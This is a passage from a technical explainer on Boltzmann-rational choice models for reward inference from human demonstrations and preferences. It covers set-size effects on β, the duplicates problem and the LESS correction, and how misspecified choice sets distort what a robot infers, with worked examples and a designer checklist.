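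Researchers sometimes use the same β for different set sizes without checking that it fits. Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, had 240 students rate ceramic mugs on a seven-point scale, in sets of 4 to 24. They converted the ratings into choice probabilities with β = ln 2 throughout, which doubles an option's odds for each extra point. If one mug is rated 7 and the rest are rated 4, the higher-rated mug has a 73% chance of being chosen from a set of four and a 26% chance from a set of 24. These percentages are calculated from ratings rather than observed choices, so they provide no evidence that one β suits every set size.

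### The duplicates problem

For demonstrations, the number of options, *n*, is partly the designer's decision. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone crossing a city chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport, not between all physically possible routes. The designer can therefore describe the same journey as a choice among three options or among millions. Even if the designer decides to count routes, dividing the map into smaller squares produces more of them. These decisions can change the behaviour that the Boltzmann model predicts for the same person in the same city, even at a fixed β.

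The model treats every option as separate, however similar it is to the others. If there are two equally good paths round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 50%. If the designer adds two more paths on the right that are nearly identical to the existing one, the probability of going left drops to 25%. Economists have known this as the duplicates problem since the 1960s.

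Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a model that corrects for it. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It adapts a rule from economics in which a person first picks a kind of option and then picks an option of that kind. The probability density of a trajectory ξ is

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp\big(R(\phi(\xi))\big)}{\int s\big(\phi(\xi), \bar\xi\big)\, d\bar\xi}$$

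Here φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, such as its length and its distance from a laptop, and *R* is the reward, with β absorbed into it. The function *s* measures how similar the trajectory is to another trajectory, $\bar\xi$. It is largest when their features are identical and decreases along a bell curve as their features become more different. The denominator adds up this similarity over all trajectories, so it measures how crowded the feature space is around ξ. With a finite list of options, the integral becomes a sum.

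In the obstacle example, let *s* be 1 for identical paths and 0 for paths on opposite sides. The left path has a density of 1 and each of the three right-hand paths has a density of 3. Each right-hand path therefore gets a third of the left path's weight, and the probability of going left returns to 50%.

The correction can greatly change the effect of set size. With β = 3 and 99 worse options, the Boltzmann model gives the best option a 17% chance of being chosen. If those 99 are near-copies of one another and unlike the best option, LESS gives the best option a 95% chance, the same as if it had only one competitor. When there are only two options, both have the same density, so LESS reduces to Bradley–Terry and cannot explain the lopsided votes between related chatbots that Bakshi and colleagues found.

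### A test on 77 people

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction with online participants, who chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. To measure any general preference for one side, they showed a control group one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose left. Another group of 37 people saw the same two paths plus two similar ones on the right.

| | Share choosing left, with three paths on the right |
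|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (*p* < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (*p* = 0.4). But with 37 people, the 95% interval for the observed share is roughly 26% to 57%. The test also treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it came from only 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the *p*-value for the Boltzmann comparison to about 0.08. The result favours LESS, but a designer would want a larger replication before relying on it.

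The study also did not test how LESS measures similarity. The researchers set the densities to 1 and 3 by hand, which treats the three right-hand paths as identical. If they had given any two of those paths a similarity of about 0.63 instead of 1, the model would have predicted the observed 41%. Similarity is therefore adjustable, and the model makes a real prediction only if a designer fixes it before looking at the choices.

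The bandwidth σ, the width of the bell curve, controls how similar two trajectories are counted as being. At a very small bandwidth, each trajectory resembles only itself, and at a very large one, all trajectories resemble each other equally. LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model at both extremes, unless some options are exact duplicates. Bobu and colleagues choose σ by maximising the likelihood of a sample of trajectories under the resulting density estimate. As printed, their formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, so maximising the likelihood always drives σ to zero. An implementation should leave out that term.

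### How crowding distorts the inferred reward

The duplicates problem affects inference as well as prediction. Suppose one path goes left, three near-identical paths go right, and β is 1. The system considers two hypotheses, that the left side is better by two units and that the right side is better by two units. The table shows how much one choice multiplies the odds that the side the person took is better.

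| The person takes | Boltzmann | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| A path on the right | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| The path on the left | 16.5 | 7.4 |

Reward inference with the Boltzmann model learns too little from choices that have many similar alternatives and too much from choices that have few. One demonstrator who happens to take an unusual route can therefore affect the inferred reward more than several who take common routes.

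Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrators in a small grid, using 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of two models, LESS and the Boltzmann model. Inference was more accurate when it assumed the same model that the demonstrators followed. Whether LESS is the better method therefore depends on how people actually choose.

The researchers also collected demonstrations from 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a mug. A robot arm has too many possible paths to list, so the system has to estimate the denominator from a sample of them, and a different sample gives a different posterior. For one demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann model when both used samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths. The difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000 paths.

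When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS became less consistent than Boltzmann inference. They suggest that the few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the Boltzmann inference and so produce the same answer every time. Being more consistent in this way is not necessarily better. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment could not show which method was more accurate.

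### Ranking several answers instead of two

Developers who collect judgements of chatbot answers can show raters four answers instead of two and ask for the best, or for a full ranking. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices. The rater picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two:

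$$P(a \succ b \succ c \succ d) = \frac{e^{\beta r_a}}{e^{\beta r_a}+e^{\beta r_b}+e^{\beta r_c}+e^{\beta r_d}} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta r_b}}{e^{\beta r_b}+e^{\beta r_c}+e^{\beta r_d}} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta r_c}}{e^{\beta r_c}+e^{\beta r_d}}$$

The formula uses the same β for all three choices, even though the set shrinks from four options to two. For simple stimuli this may do little harm, since β for four lines was only 12% lower than for two. Four long answers take far more time and memory to compare than four lines, so β could drop more for them.

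A designer can check this with calibration sets in which one answer is better by a known amount and the rest are equal. The person in the earlier calibration example, whose β was 1.73, should find the best of four answers 65% of the time when it is better by one unit. If the person finds it only 55% of the time, β for sets of four is 1.3, and the designer should use that value for those choices. Telling these two accuracies apart reliably takes about 170 sets, so it makes sense to pool data from several raters before estimating the change in β.

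Another approach is to split each ranking into pairs and train on them with Bradley–Terry. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, but they are not independent judgements. If a rater misreads the best answer and puts it last, that one mistake makes three of the six pairs wrong. Treating the pairs as independent evidence makes the system too confident, even if β is correct for pairs that raters compare directly.

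The order of the options also matters, because raters may not read them all with equal care. In the timed version of the sums experiment, 53% of participants searched the screen from top to bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was further down. Showing the answers in a random order keeps the same answer from always being skipped, though it does not make people read the last one.

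Similar answers are a particular risk when one language model writes all four. If three are paraphrases of each other and the fourth takes a different approach, the Boltzmann model will overestimate the evidence from a vote for the fourth and underestimate the evidence from a vote for a paraphrase. The simplest remedy is to remove near-copies before anyone sees them. If they have to stay, the designer can weight them as LESS does, using a measure of similarity chosen before collecting the votes.

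## Specifying what the person could have chosen

A robot can infer the wrong preferences from a person's choice if it wrongly assumes that the person noticed every option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a shop that stocks two packets of peanuts. One is cheap and dull-looking and contains more nuts, while the other is expensive and flashy. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. If the robot assumes that the shopper saw both, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

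The shopper chose the best packet they knew about, so no estimate of their noise would fix this. The error is in the assumed choice set, $C_R$, which contains a packet missing from the actual choice set, $C_H$.

### How the wrong options get into the set

Sometimes a person has no way to carry out an option. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations with a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time, although the arm can move along several at once. A robot trained to copy the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while one rewarded for progress towards the goal took 12 seconds. The demonstrators were competent, but the joystick made their movements slow and segmented. If $C_R$ had contained every movement the arm can make, the demonstrators would have seemed to prefer moving that way.

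A person may also fail to notice an option. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) simulates someone who steers towards a goal past lava but can see only a short distance ahead. A safe route that begins out of sight belongs in the robot's list of possible routes, but not in the person's.

People may never consider an option even when it is in plain view. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, someone shows a robot how to carry a cup and concentrates on keeping it upright and avoiding collisions. They can see a nearby laptop, but they don't compare paths by distance from it.

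### Do people really consider only part of a menu?

In the experiments on sums and snacks, people stopped before they had examined everything. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, tested on a larger scale whether people consider whole menus, using 12,297 choices by 2,135 people. Each menu had one to five lotteries and a default option that paid 12 tokens for certain. To work out a lottery's prizes, participants had to add and subtract five numbers at the hardest level and three at the middle level. At the easiest level, they could read the prizes directly. Each participant saw the same menu at all three levels, and more people took the default when the sums were longer.

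The researchers first tested the random utility model, in which people consider the whole menu and pick their favourite option, which can differ between people and occasions. The Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed β is a special case of this model. They rejected random utility on the pooled data (*p* = 0.0037), but not at the high cost alone (*p* = 0.90) or the low cost alone (*p* = 0.53). At the medium cost, the evidence against it was weak (*p* = 0.09). They also rejected full consideration with a single distribution of preferences across all three cost levels (*p* < 0.002).

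They could not reject a model called logit attention (*p* = 0.26 on the pooled data). It gives every subset of the menu an attention weight, and the probability that a person considers a subset is its weight divided by the total for all subsets of that menu. The person then picks the best lottery in the subset, or takes the default if the subset is empty. Fitting this model to the full menu of five lotteries gave the following estimates:

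| Cost of working out the prizes | Considered all five lotteries | Missed their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| High | 21% | 24% |
| Medium | 62% | 17% |
| Low | 91% | 4% |

Most people who skipped some lotteries still considered their favourite. The published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023), reached the same conclusion about both models.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of choices. Each person made about six choices. The researchers describe these as independent, and if the test treats them that way, the pooled *p*-value is too small. The results also don't rule out a Boltzmann model in which β changes with the menu, and Duffy and colleagues found that kind of change in their experiment on lines. The percentages in the table also depend on the assumption that people take the default only when they have considered nothing else. But by the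 researchers' calculations, a very risk-averse person would rank the certain 12 tokens above four of the five lotteries.

### Overlooked or disliked?

If 30% of shoppers never notice a cheap packet, sales are the same as if those shoppers noticed it and ranked it last. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) proves this more generally. A model in which people consider only some options has a counterpart in which they consider all of them and the choice probabilities are the same, as long as the options people consider don't change with prices.

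This is convenient for an economist studying how a price change affects consumers, because both models give the same answer. It is a problem for reward inference, because a robot can hand the shopper the packet they overlooked, and then it matters whether they would like it.

Changing the menu can separate the two explanations, if the designer is willing to assume how attention works. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) models a person who considers each option with some fixed probability and picks the best of those considered. Suppose they prefer A to B, notice A 60% of the time and, independently, notice B 50% of the time. They choose A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time (when they notice B but not A) and nothing the remaining 20%. If the designer removes B, A's share stays at 60%. If the designer removes A, B's share rises to 50%. The designer can infer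 from this asymmetry that the person prefers A to B. Under the Boltzmann model, removing B would instead raise A's share to 75%.

Aguiar and colleagues rejected a version of this model, extended to people with different preferences, at the low cost (*p* = 0.02) but not at the high cost (*p* = 0.27). Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, prove that asymmetries in how demand responds can also separate consideration from preference in several standard demand models. Such methods need many choices under varied conditions, but a robot may have only a handful of demonstrations.

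### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues classify mismatches by how the two sets overlap and by where the best option lies. The best option is the one with the highest true reward in either set.

| | $C_R$ is a subset of $C_H$: it omits real options | $C_R$ is a superset of $C_H$: it adds options the person lacked | The sets overlap: $C_R$ does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option is in both sets | A1 | A2 | A3 |
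| Best option is only in $C_R$ | Impossible | B2 | B3 |

The peanut example belongs to B2 if the shopper would have preferred the cheap packet. In the lottery experiment, suppose a system assumed that people at the high cost level chose from the full menu. It would be in B2 for the 24% who did not consider their favourite lottery, and in A2 for roughly another 55%, who considered their favourite but not every lottery.

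Freedman and colleagues define no class for cases where the best option lies only in $C_H$. A person who always picks the best option would then choose something outside $C_R$, to which the system gave a probability of zero. The system could immediately detect that its set was wrong, and they recommend that it fall back on some safe behaviour. In the five remaining classes, they consider only choices inside $C_R$. The Boltzmann formula gives every option in the set a positive probability, so no such choice contradicts the model. A choice may be unlikely under one reward function, but the system can account for it by switching to another.

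This check can miss errors in $C_R$. A person who chooses noisily may pick an inferior option that $C_R$ contains, even though $C_R$ omits their favourite. And if the designer puts every possible trajectory into $C_R$, or builds $C_R$ around the observed demonstration, no demonstration can fall outside it.

### What each mismatch did in simulation

Freedman and colleagues measured how much assuming the wrong set of options harms reward inference, using four simulated grids of 20 × 20 squares. A demonstration was a path of up to 35 steps from the upper left corner. Its reward depended on how much lava it crossed, how many steps it took and whether it reached the goal in the lower right corner, which was worth 2. The robot was given the value of the goal but had to infer the weights on lava and steps.

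For each grid, the researchers listed every path that was optimal under at least one candidate reward function and drew $C_H$ and $C_R$ at random from that list. Six pairs of sets in each grid gave 24 cases per class. Each case went as follows:

1. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in $C_H$, without noise.
2. The robot computed one posterior using $C_H$ and another using $C_R$, both with the Boltzmann-rational model.
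3. For each posterior, the robot averaged the candidate reward functions and followed the path that scored best under the average.

Regret here is the true reward earned after inference with the correct set minus that earned after inference with $C_R$. It can be negative, because one demonstration leaves even correct inference uncertain, and a wrong set can push the robot towards the truth by chance. The researchers also measured entropy change, the posterior's entropy under the correct set minus its entropy under $C_R$. A positive value means the wrong set made the robot overconfident.

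| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | Too high (mean entropy change 0.256) |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | Too low (mean entropy change −0.256) |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | Too high |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | Too low |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | No clear tendency |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often did not change how much reward the robot earned. The mean for B3 depends heavily on one case with a regret of 24.7, about twelve times the value of the goal. Without that case the mean would be 1.07, still far above the means of the other classes. With only 24 cases, the means for B2 and B3 are both less than two standard errors above zero. The experiment is better evidence that B3 can lead to very large regret, since the worst regret in A3 or B2 was 1.6.

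The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, which would not happen with independent random draws. The A2 cases are therefore almost certainly the A1 cases with the two sets swapped, and they add no separate evidence.

### How a choice can teach the opposite of the truth

In class B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in $C_R$. Suppose a person who dislikes lava can take a path with three squares of lava or one with six, and takes the path with three. The robot considers three equally likely hypotheses: each square of lava costs the person one unit of reward, makes no difference, or adds one unit. With β = 1, its conclusions depend on the assumed set as follows:

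| Lava squares on the paths in $C_R$ | Avoids lava | Indifferent | Seeks lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 (correct) | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| 0, 3 and 6 (class B2) | 11% | 78% | 11% |
| 0 and 3 (class B3) | 3% | 33% | 64% |

Adding the lava-free path makes it seem that the person turned down a better option. In B2 the path with six squares is still in the set, and the person's rejection of it is evidence that they dislike lava. In B3 that path is missing and every alternative has less lava than the chosen path, so the robot wrongly learns that the person likes lava.

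This can't happen in A3, because the person picks the best option of all. In B2, $C_R$ contains all of $C_H$, so if the person had an option worse than the one they chose, $C_R$ includes it.

One of Freedman and colleagues' cases has the same structure. The person had two poor paths available and took the one with slightly less lava. With a B2 set, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but wrongly inferred that they liked long routes. With a B3 set, in which the chosen path was the longest and had the most lava, the robot inferred that the person liked both long routes and lava.

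The effect of a mismatch on confidence is less predictable than the simulation results suggest. Suppose $C_H$ holds the paths with zero and three lava squares, and the person picks the lava-free one. Adding the path with six lava squares to $C_R$, a class A2 mismatch, raises the probability that they avoid lava from 64% to 74%, whereas A2 usually lowered confidence in the simulations.

### When the errors cancel out

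Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is exactly zero under two conditions. The person must give the same feedback, *c*, whichever set they choose from. For any two sets *X* and *Y*, it must also be as likely that *X* is the actual set and *Y* the assumed set as the other way round.

Let *V*(*X*) be the true reward that the robot earns after interpreting *c* as a choice from *X*, with β fixed.

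1. If the actual set is *X* and the robot assumes *Y*, correct inference would earn *V*(*X*) but the robot earns *V*(*Y*). The regret is *V*(*X*) − *V*(*Y*).
2. If the actual set is *Y* and the robot assumes *X*, the person still gives *c*. The regret is therefore *V*(*Y*) − *V*(*X*), the same number with the opposite sign.
3. The two cases are equally likely, so they cancel. Every mismatch has a partner of this kind, so the average over all of them is zero.

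The first condition holds in the A classes if the person never errs, because their favourite is in both sets and they always pick it. A1 and A2 are each other's reverse, and A3 is its own reverse, which is consistent with A3's mean regret of −0.001. The condition fails in the B classes, where the person can't choose the best option. It also fails for people who choose with noise, because their choice then depends on the other options in the set.

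When the person's choices are noisy, there is also less reason to expect a wrong choice set to help. If the person chooses from $C_H$ exactly as the robot's Boltzmann model assumes, and the true reward function is drawn at random from the robot's prior, then no method earns more reward on average than Bayesian inference with the correct set, so a fixed wrong set can at best match it.

The second condition is also unrealistic, because it requires designers to leave out real options as often as they add ones the person did not have. The usual choice set for demonstrations contains every possible trajectory, so it can only err by adding options. Even if errors did cancel across many robots, each user would still be affected by the mismatch in their own robot.

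Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large $C_R$, based on their results for A2 and B3. *I Know What You Meant* finds that overestimating the choice set makes robots risk-seeking and underestimating it makes them risk-averse. The next section weighs the advice and the effect of β against this finding.

### A more realistic bias, and noisy choosers

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic, so they also tested a bias that people might plausibly have. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because the word "goal" can suggest the end of the task. For the robot, reaching the goal was only one source of reward, so $C_R$ also contained a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a long path through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the lava-free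 path, and its regret was 0.666, about three times the mean for B2.

Wrongly assuming one option caused this damage, but this is only one example. The simulation also fixed the true reward function in advance. If a real person never considered stopping short of the goal, it might be because reaching it was worth more than 2 to them.

All these simulated people chose without noise, in small worlds with only two unknown weights. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, shows that assuming the wrong set of options also distorts inference from noisy choices. In this simulation, 1,000 people each considered 10 of 100 products and chose among them with Boltzmann noise. The products had two desirable features and a price, and people valued the first feature half as much as the second. A model that assumed people considered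 all 100 products overestimated that ratio by 32%, while a model given the true sets was off by less than 1%. This is probably because the process that selected the ten products gave the two features equal weight, and a model that omits this process attributes part of its effect to preference.

### Finding out what the person considered

The obvious method is to ask people which options they considered, but as Guevara notes, people misremember which options they evaluated, and the options they name may partly reflect what they like. Inferring the set of considered options from choices is also difficult, because 100 options have about 10³⁰ subsets. For routes, Cundy and Filan reduced the number of possible sets to about 700 by allowing at most three options, each leading to one of 16 destinations.

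A person's past choices can also be used as the set of options they could have chosen. Guevara proves that this gives accurate estimates in the long run if the options and their features stay the same. In the simulation, sets built from five past choices and the current one left a bias of 4.6%, which was not statistically significant. When the features changed between choices, the estimated ratio was 13% too low. That bias largely disappeared with 40 past choices, but only because most of the sets were then complete.

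Another approach is to change what the person considers. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for another demonstration. Someone who has just heard the laptop mentioned is more likely to compare paths by their distance from it, which brings $C_H$ closer to $C_R$.

### A checklist for the assumed set

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a system that constructs alternatives differently for each kind of feedback. It compares a demonstration with slightly deformed copies of itself. It compares a correction with the robot's original movement and with deformed copies of the correction. For a ranking, it uses only the paths the person ranked.

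Whatever the feedback, the designer should write down $C_R$ before looking at the choices and log every choice that falls outside it.

For demonstrations:

- Start with the paths that the person can produce through the interface, which may be far fewer than the robot can perform. Account for limits on speed, movement, visibility and time.
- Give the person a known reward function, as in calibration, and look for good paths that they never produce. Remove those paths from $C_R$, or train the person to use them.
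- Keep inferior paths that the person could easily have taken. Without them, a poor demonstration may be the worst option in the set.
- Repeat the inference without each alternative that strongly affects the result. If the conclusion changes, show that alternative to the person and ask whether they would have preferred it.

For corrections:

- Include the option of leaving the robot alone.
- Include only pushes that the person had the reach, strength and time to make.
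- If the person had to react quickly, treat the push as an improvement on the robot's plan and not as the best of all possible pushes.
- Check whether the person could see where the robot was heading. If not, they may not have known what they were correcting.

For rankings:

- Include only the items on the screen, and a "no preference" answer if the interface offers one.
- Record which items the person opened or scrolled to, and treat the rank of an unopened item as missing instead of low.

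## Whether to assume too many options or too few

Designers rarely know exactly which options a person had, so they need to decide whether to risk assuming too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues recommend a large assumed choice set, $C_R$, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one in *I Know What You Meant*.

In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough, and can at best avoid tipping the cup over completely. A robot that assumes the person could have shown it any movement infers that they wanted to spill coffee, and learns to spill it too.

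### The argument for a small set

Jonnavittula and Losey analyse a person who always picks the best option they have, and a robot that knows this. In the Boltzmann-rational model, this means that β is infinite. They also assume that $C_R$ contains the observed choice and that no two trajectories have the same reward. Each candidate reward function then gives the observed choice a probability of one if it is the best option in $C_R$, and zero otherwise. They prove the following:

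- **Confidence.** A larger $C_R$ contains more options that the choice has to beat, so it can only rule out more reward functions. Overestimating the set therefore makes the robot overconfident, and underestimating it makes the robot underconfident. The paper calls this "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse", but it measures only the entropy of the posterior, compared with that of a robot that knows the actual set, $C_H$.
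- **Worst case for a large set.** $C_R$ may contain an option that the person would have preferred but did not have. The robot then rules out the true reward function and can become certain of a wrong one.
- **Worst case for a small set.** If $C_R$ contains only the observed choice, every reward function explains it equally well. The posterior equals the prior, so the robot learns nothing.

Some of these results need conditions that the proofs do not state. The result on confidence holds if all the candidates start out equally likely. But if one starts at 98% and two others at 1% each, ruling out the first makes the robot less certain. The robot can also become certain of a wrong reward function only if the observed choice is the best in $C_R$ under some candidate. Suppose the only candidates are "spill as little as possible" and "spill as much as possible", and $C_R$ runs from no spill to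 a full spill. A perfectly rational person would never spill three quarters of the cup under either candidate, so that choice has zero probability under both, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

The reassuring worst case for small sets depends on the person never making mistakes. Suppose someone who wants the cup upright can spill 50%, 75% or 100% of the coffee. If their reward is minus the fraction spilled and β is 5, they will spill 75% by mistake about a fifth of the time. Suppose also that the robot initially considers it equally likely that the person wants the cup upright or wants to spill. If the robot has the correct set of options, seeing the person spill 75% leaves its belief in "upright" at 50%. If its set omits the 100% option, that belief falls to 22%, so a small set can also lead the robot toward the wrong hypothesis.

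### Building the set from the demonstrations

A robot could simply wait for the person to show it everything they can do. Jonnavittula and Losey show why this takes too long. If the person has $n$ options with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that they show a given worst option at least once in $N$ demonstrations is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{n-2+e^{\beta}}{n-1+e^{\beta}}\right)^{N}$$

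With two options and β = 5, this is 29% after 50 demonstrations, and reaching 95% would take about 450. At β = 1, ten demonstrations are enough, because people who choose less reliably reveal more about what else they could have done.

The robot therefore has to generate the alternatives. The algorithm starts with the person's demonstrations and adds trajectories that are similar to them or simpler to produce, in three ways:

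- **Noisy deformations.** The robot randomly perturbs the demonstrated path, as if the person had made small joystick errors.
- **Sparser inputs.** The robot looks for a similar path that takes less joystick input.
- **Steadier inputs.** The robot looks for a similar path on which the joystick commands change less from one moment to the next.

For a demonstration ξ, let $g(U)$ be the trajectory that the sequence of joystick inputs $U = (u_1, u_2, \dots)$ produces. To find sparser and steadier inputs, the robot minimises, respectively,

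$$\|\xi-g(U)\|^2+\lambda\|U\|_1^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\xi-g(U)\|^2+\lambda\sum_t\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|^2$$

where λ sets how much similarity to give up for simplicity. The robot then applies the Boltzmann-rational model with the demonstrations and these alternatives as $C_R$. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that this implicitly treats the demonstrations as the limit of what the person can do.

The robot may learn little from noisy deformations alone. If the person spills 75% and the deformed paths spill 65% and 85%, the person's choice is in the middle of the set, so the robot's belief in "upright" stays at 50%. Adding simpler inputs to the set can raise that belief. If moving the arm also tilts the cup, a person who makes fewer corrections will spill more, so the demonstration looks like an effort to keep the cup level.

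### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Jonnavittula and Losey compared their algorithm with three others. One knew the actual choice set, one assumed that the person could provide any demonstration, and one used only noisy deformations. They ran all four in four simulated environments, with people of varying β, so these tests did not assume perfect rationality. The simulated people had the following limitations:

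| Environment | What the person wants | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | To reach a goal without touching lava | They see only a short distance |
| Cartpole | To balance a pole on a cart | They cannot change their input often |
| Lander | To land a craft on the moon | They cannot change their input often |
| Swarm | To steer three cars past obstacles | They control one car at a time |

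The robot that allowed any demonstration was overconfident relative to the one given the actual set, while the two that used generated alternatives were underconfident. The full algorithm generally identified what the simulated people wanted despite their poor demonstrations.

The researchers then asked ten students to teach a real seven-joint robot arm using a two-axis joystick. Each student demonstrated three tasks, three to five times each. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the system added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee while any movement across the table tilted the cup.

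The robot that assumed any demonstration was possible reproduced what the students had shown it, including the flaws. The full algorithm estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret than either alternative. The benchmark for regret here is the best trajectory under the true reward function, not a robot that knows the correct choice set. Students also rated the full algorithm significantly higher in a survey (*p* < 0.01).

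This supports small sets of options for people who can't show what they want, but the researchers had built such a limitation into every task. They did not test the algorithm on an expert, or on someone who meant to do what looked like a mistake. If a person deliberately pours out three quarters of the coffee and the simpler inputs would have emptied the cup, the algorithm will infer that they wanted to keep the cup upright. The generators also have settings that need tuning, possibly for each environment.

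### What β does to a wrong set

The coffee example shows how noise and choice set error act on each other. Suppose the person can spill only 75% or 100%, and spills 75%. The robot considers two equally likely reward functions, minus the fraction spilled ("upright") and plus the fraction spilled ("spill"). Its belief in "upright" is then:

| Spills on the paths in $C_R$ | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
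| 75% and 100% (correct) | 56% | 78% | 92% |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 38% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising β makes the robot more certain of the right answer if it assumes the correct set of options, and more certain of the wrong answer if it assumes the large set. If the set contains only the observed choice, β has no effect.

The reason is visible in the odds. Let $c$ be the fraction that the person spilled and $x$ the fraction spilled on each path in $C_R$. Dividing the likelihood under "upright" by the likelihood under "spill" and taking logarithms gives

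$$\ln\frac{P(\text{upright}\mid c)}{P(\text{spill}\mid c)}=-2\beta c+\ln\frac{\sum_x e^{\beta x}}{\sum_x e^{-\beta x}}\approx 2\beta(\bar{x}-c)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average spill in the set. The approximation is exact if the spills are spread symmetrically around their average, as in all three rows of the table. The robot is therefore asking whether the person spilled less than the average path in $C_R$. The correct set has an average of 87.5%, so a spill of 75% looks careful. The large set has an average of 50%, so the same spill looks deliberate. β multiplies the difference but does not change its sign.

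When the options are unevenly spaced, β can also determine whether a choice raises or lowers the robot's belief in "upright". At high β, the best and worst options dominate the sums, so the robot compares the choice with the midpoint between them instead of with the average. Suppose the paths spill 0, 10, 40 and 100% and the person chooses the one that spills 40%. Starting from 50%, belief in "upright" falls to 49% at β = 1 but rises to 84% at β = 10. A designer who is unsure of β should therefore run the inference at several values.

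More demonstrations don't help if the set is wrong. Each spill of 75% shifts the log odds by the same amount, so five of them at β = 1 also reduce belief in "upright" to 7.6% with the large set. The robot counts them as five pieces of evidence, although the same inability caused them all.

The number of options matters as well as their range. At β = 5, adding ten more no-spill paths to the large set reduces the belief from 7.6% to 1.0%. If the new paths are near-copies of the original one, this is the duplicates problem again. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also describes this problem for paraphrased answers from language models. Weighting the paths by similarity, as LESS does, would return the belief to 7.6%, but that belief would still be wrong because the person could not have produced even one no-spill path.

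An error in the choice set can also distort the estimate of β. Suppose a designer calibrates β by asking people to keep the cup upright, and assumes that they could produce any of the five spills. Someone who always spills 25%, the least they can, gets a β of 2.3 despite never choosing wrongly. Someone who always spills 75%, the least they can, does worse than choosing randomly from the five, so their best-fitting β is negative. If the designer doesn't allow negative values, the estimate is zero and the robot ignores this person's demonstrations. That is safer than using a default of 5, but it discards the evidence that the person avoided spilling everything. A surprisingly low β from someone who is trying hard is a reason to check the choice set.

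### Why the papers disagree about confidence

Freedman and colleagues found in simulation that assuming too many options usually made the robot underconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the robot overconfident. The person never errs in either analysis. The robot assumes this in the proofs, but in the simulations it uses the Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed, finite β, which allows for mistakes.

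At a finite β, adding an option $z$ to the set multiplies each reward function's likelihood by

$$1-P(z\mid r, C_R\cup\{z\})$$

This is the probability, under that reward function, that the person would not have picked the new option. Adding an option therefore counts most against the reward functions under which the person would have been most likely to pick it.

Suppose the person spills nothing and β = 1. If $C_R$ contains only the spills 0 and 100%, belief in "upright" is 73%. Adding a path that spills 10% reduces it to 68%, because someone who wanted the cup upright would pick the new path 40% of the time, compared with 23% for someone who wanted to spill. A perfectly rational person would never pick the 10% path, because each hypothesis has a better option, so belief in "upright" would be 100% with either set.

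When choices are noisy, assuming a larger set does not always reduce the robot's confidence. In the coffee example at β = 5, replacing the correct set with the large one lowers the entropy of the posterior from 0.77 to 0.39 bits, because the robot becomes fairly sure of the wrong answer. The overconfidence in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations also occurred with noisy people. The effect depends on which options the designer adds. Options close to the person's choice tend to weaken the evidence, while many options that are much better than anything the person could do can make the robot confident in the wrong answer.

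### Neither direction is safe by default

Freedman and colleagues favour a large set because it makes their worst class, B3, less likely and the harmless class A2 more likely.

But a designer who enlarges $C_R$ may also add an option better than any the person had, which moves a harmless case into class B2. The coffee example with five paths is in B2. The person's choice there is only the second worst in the set, but the robot still concludes the opposite of the truth.

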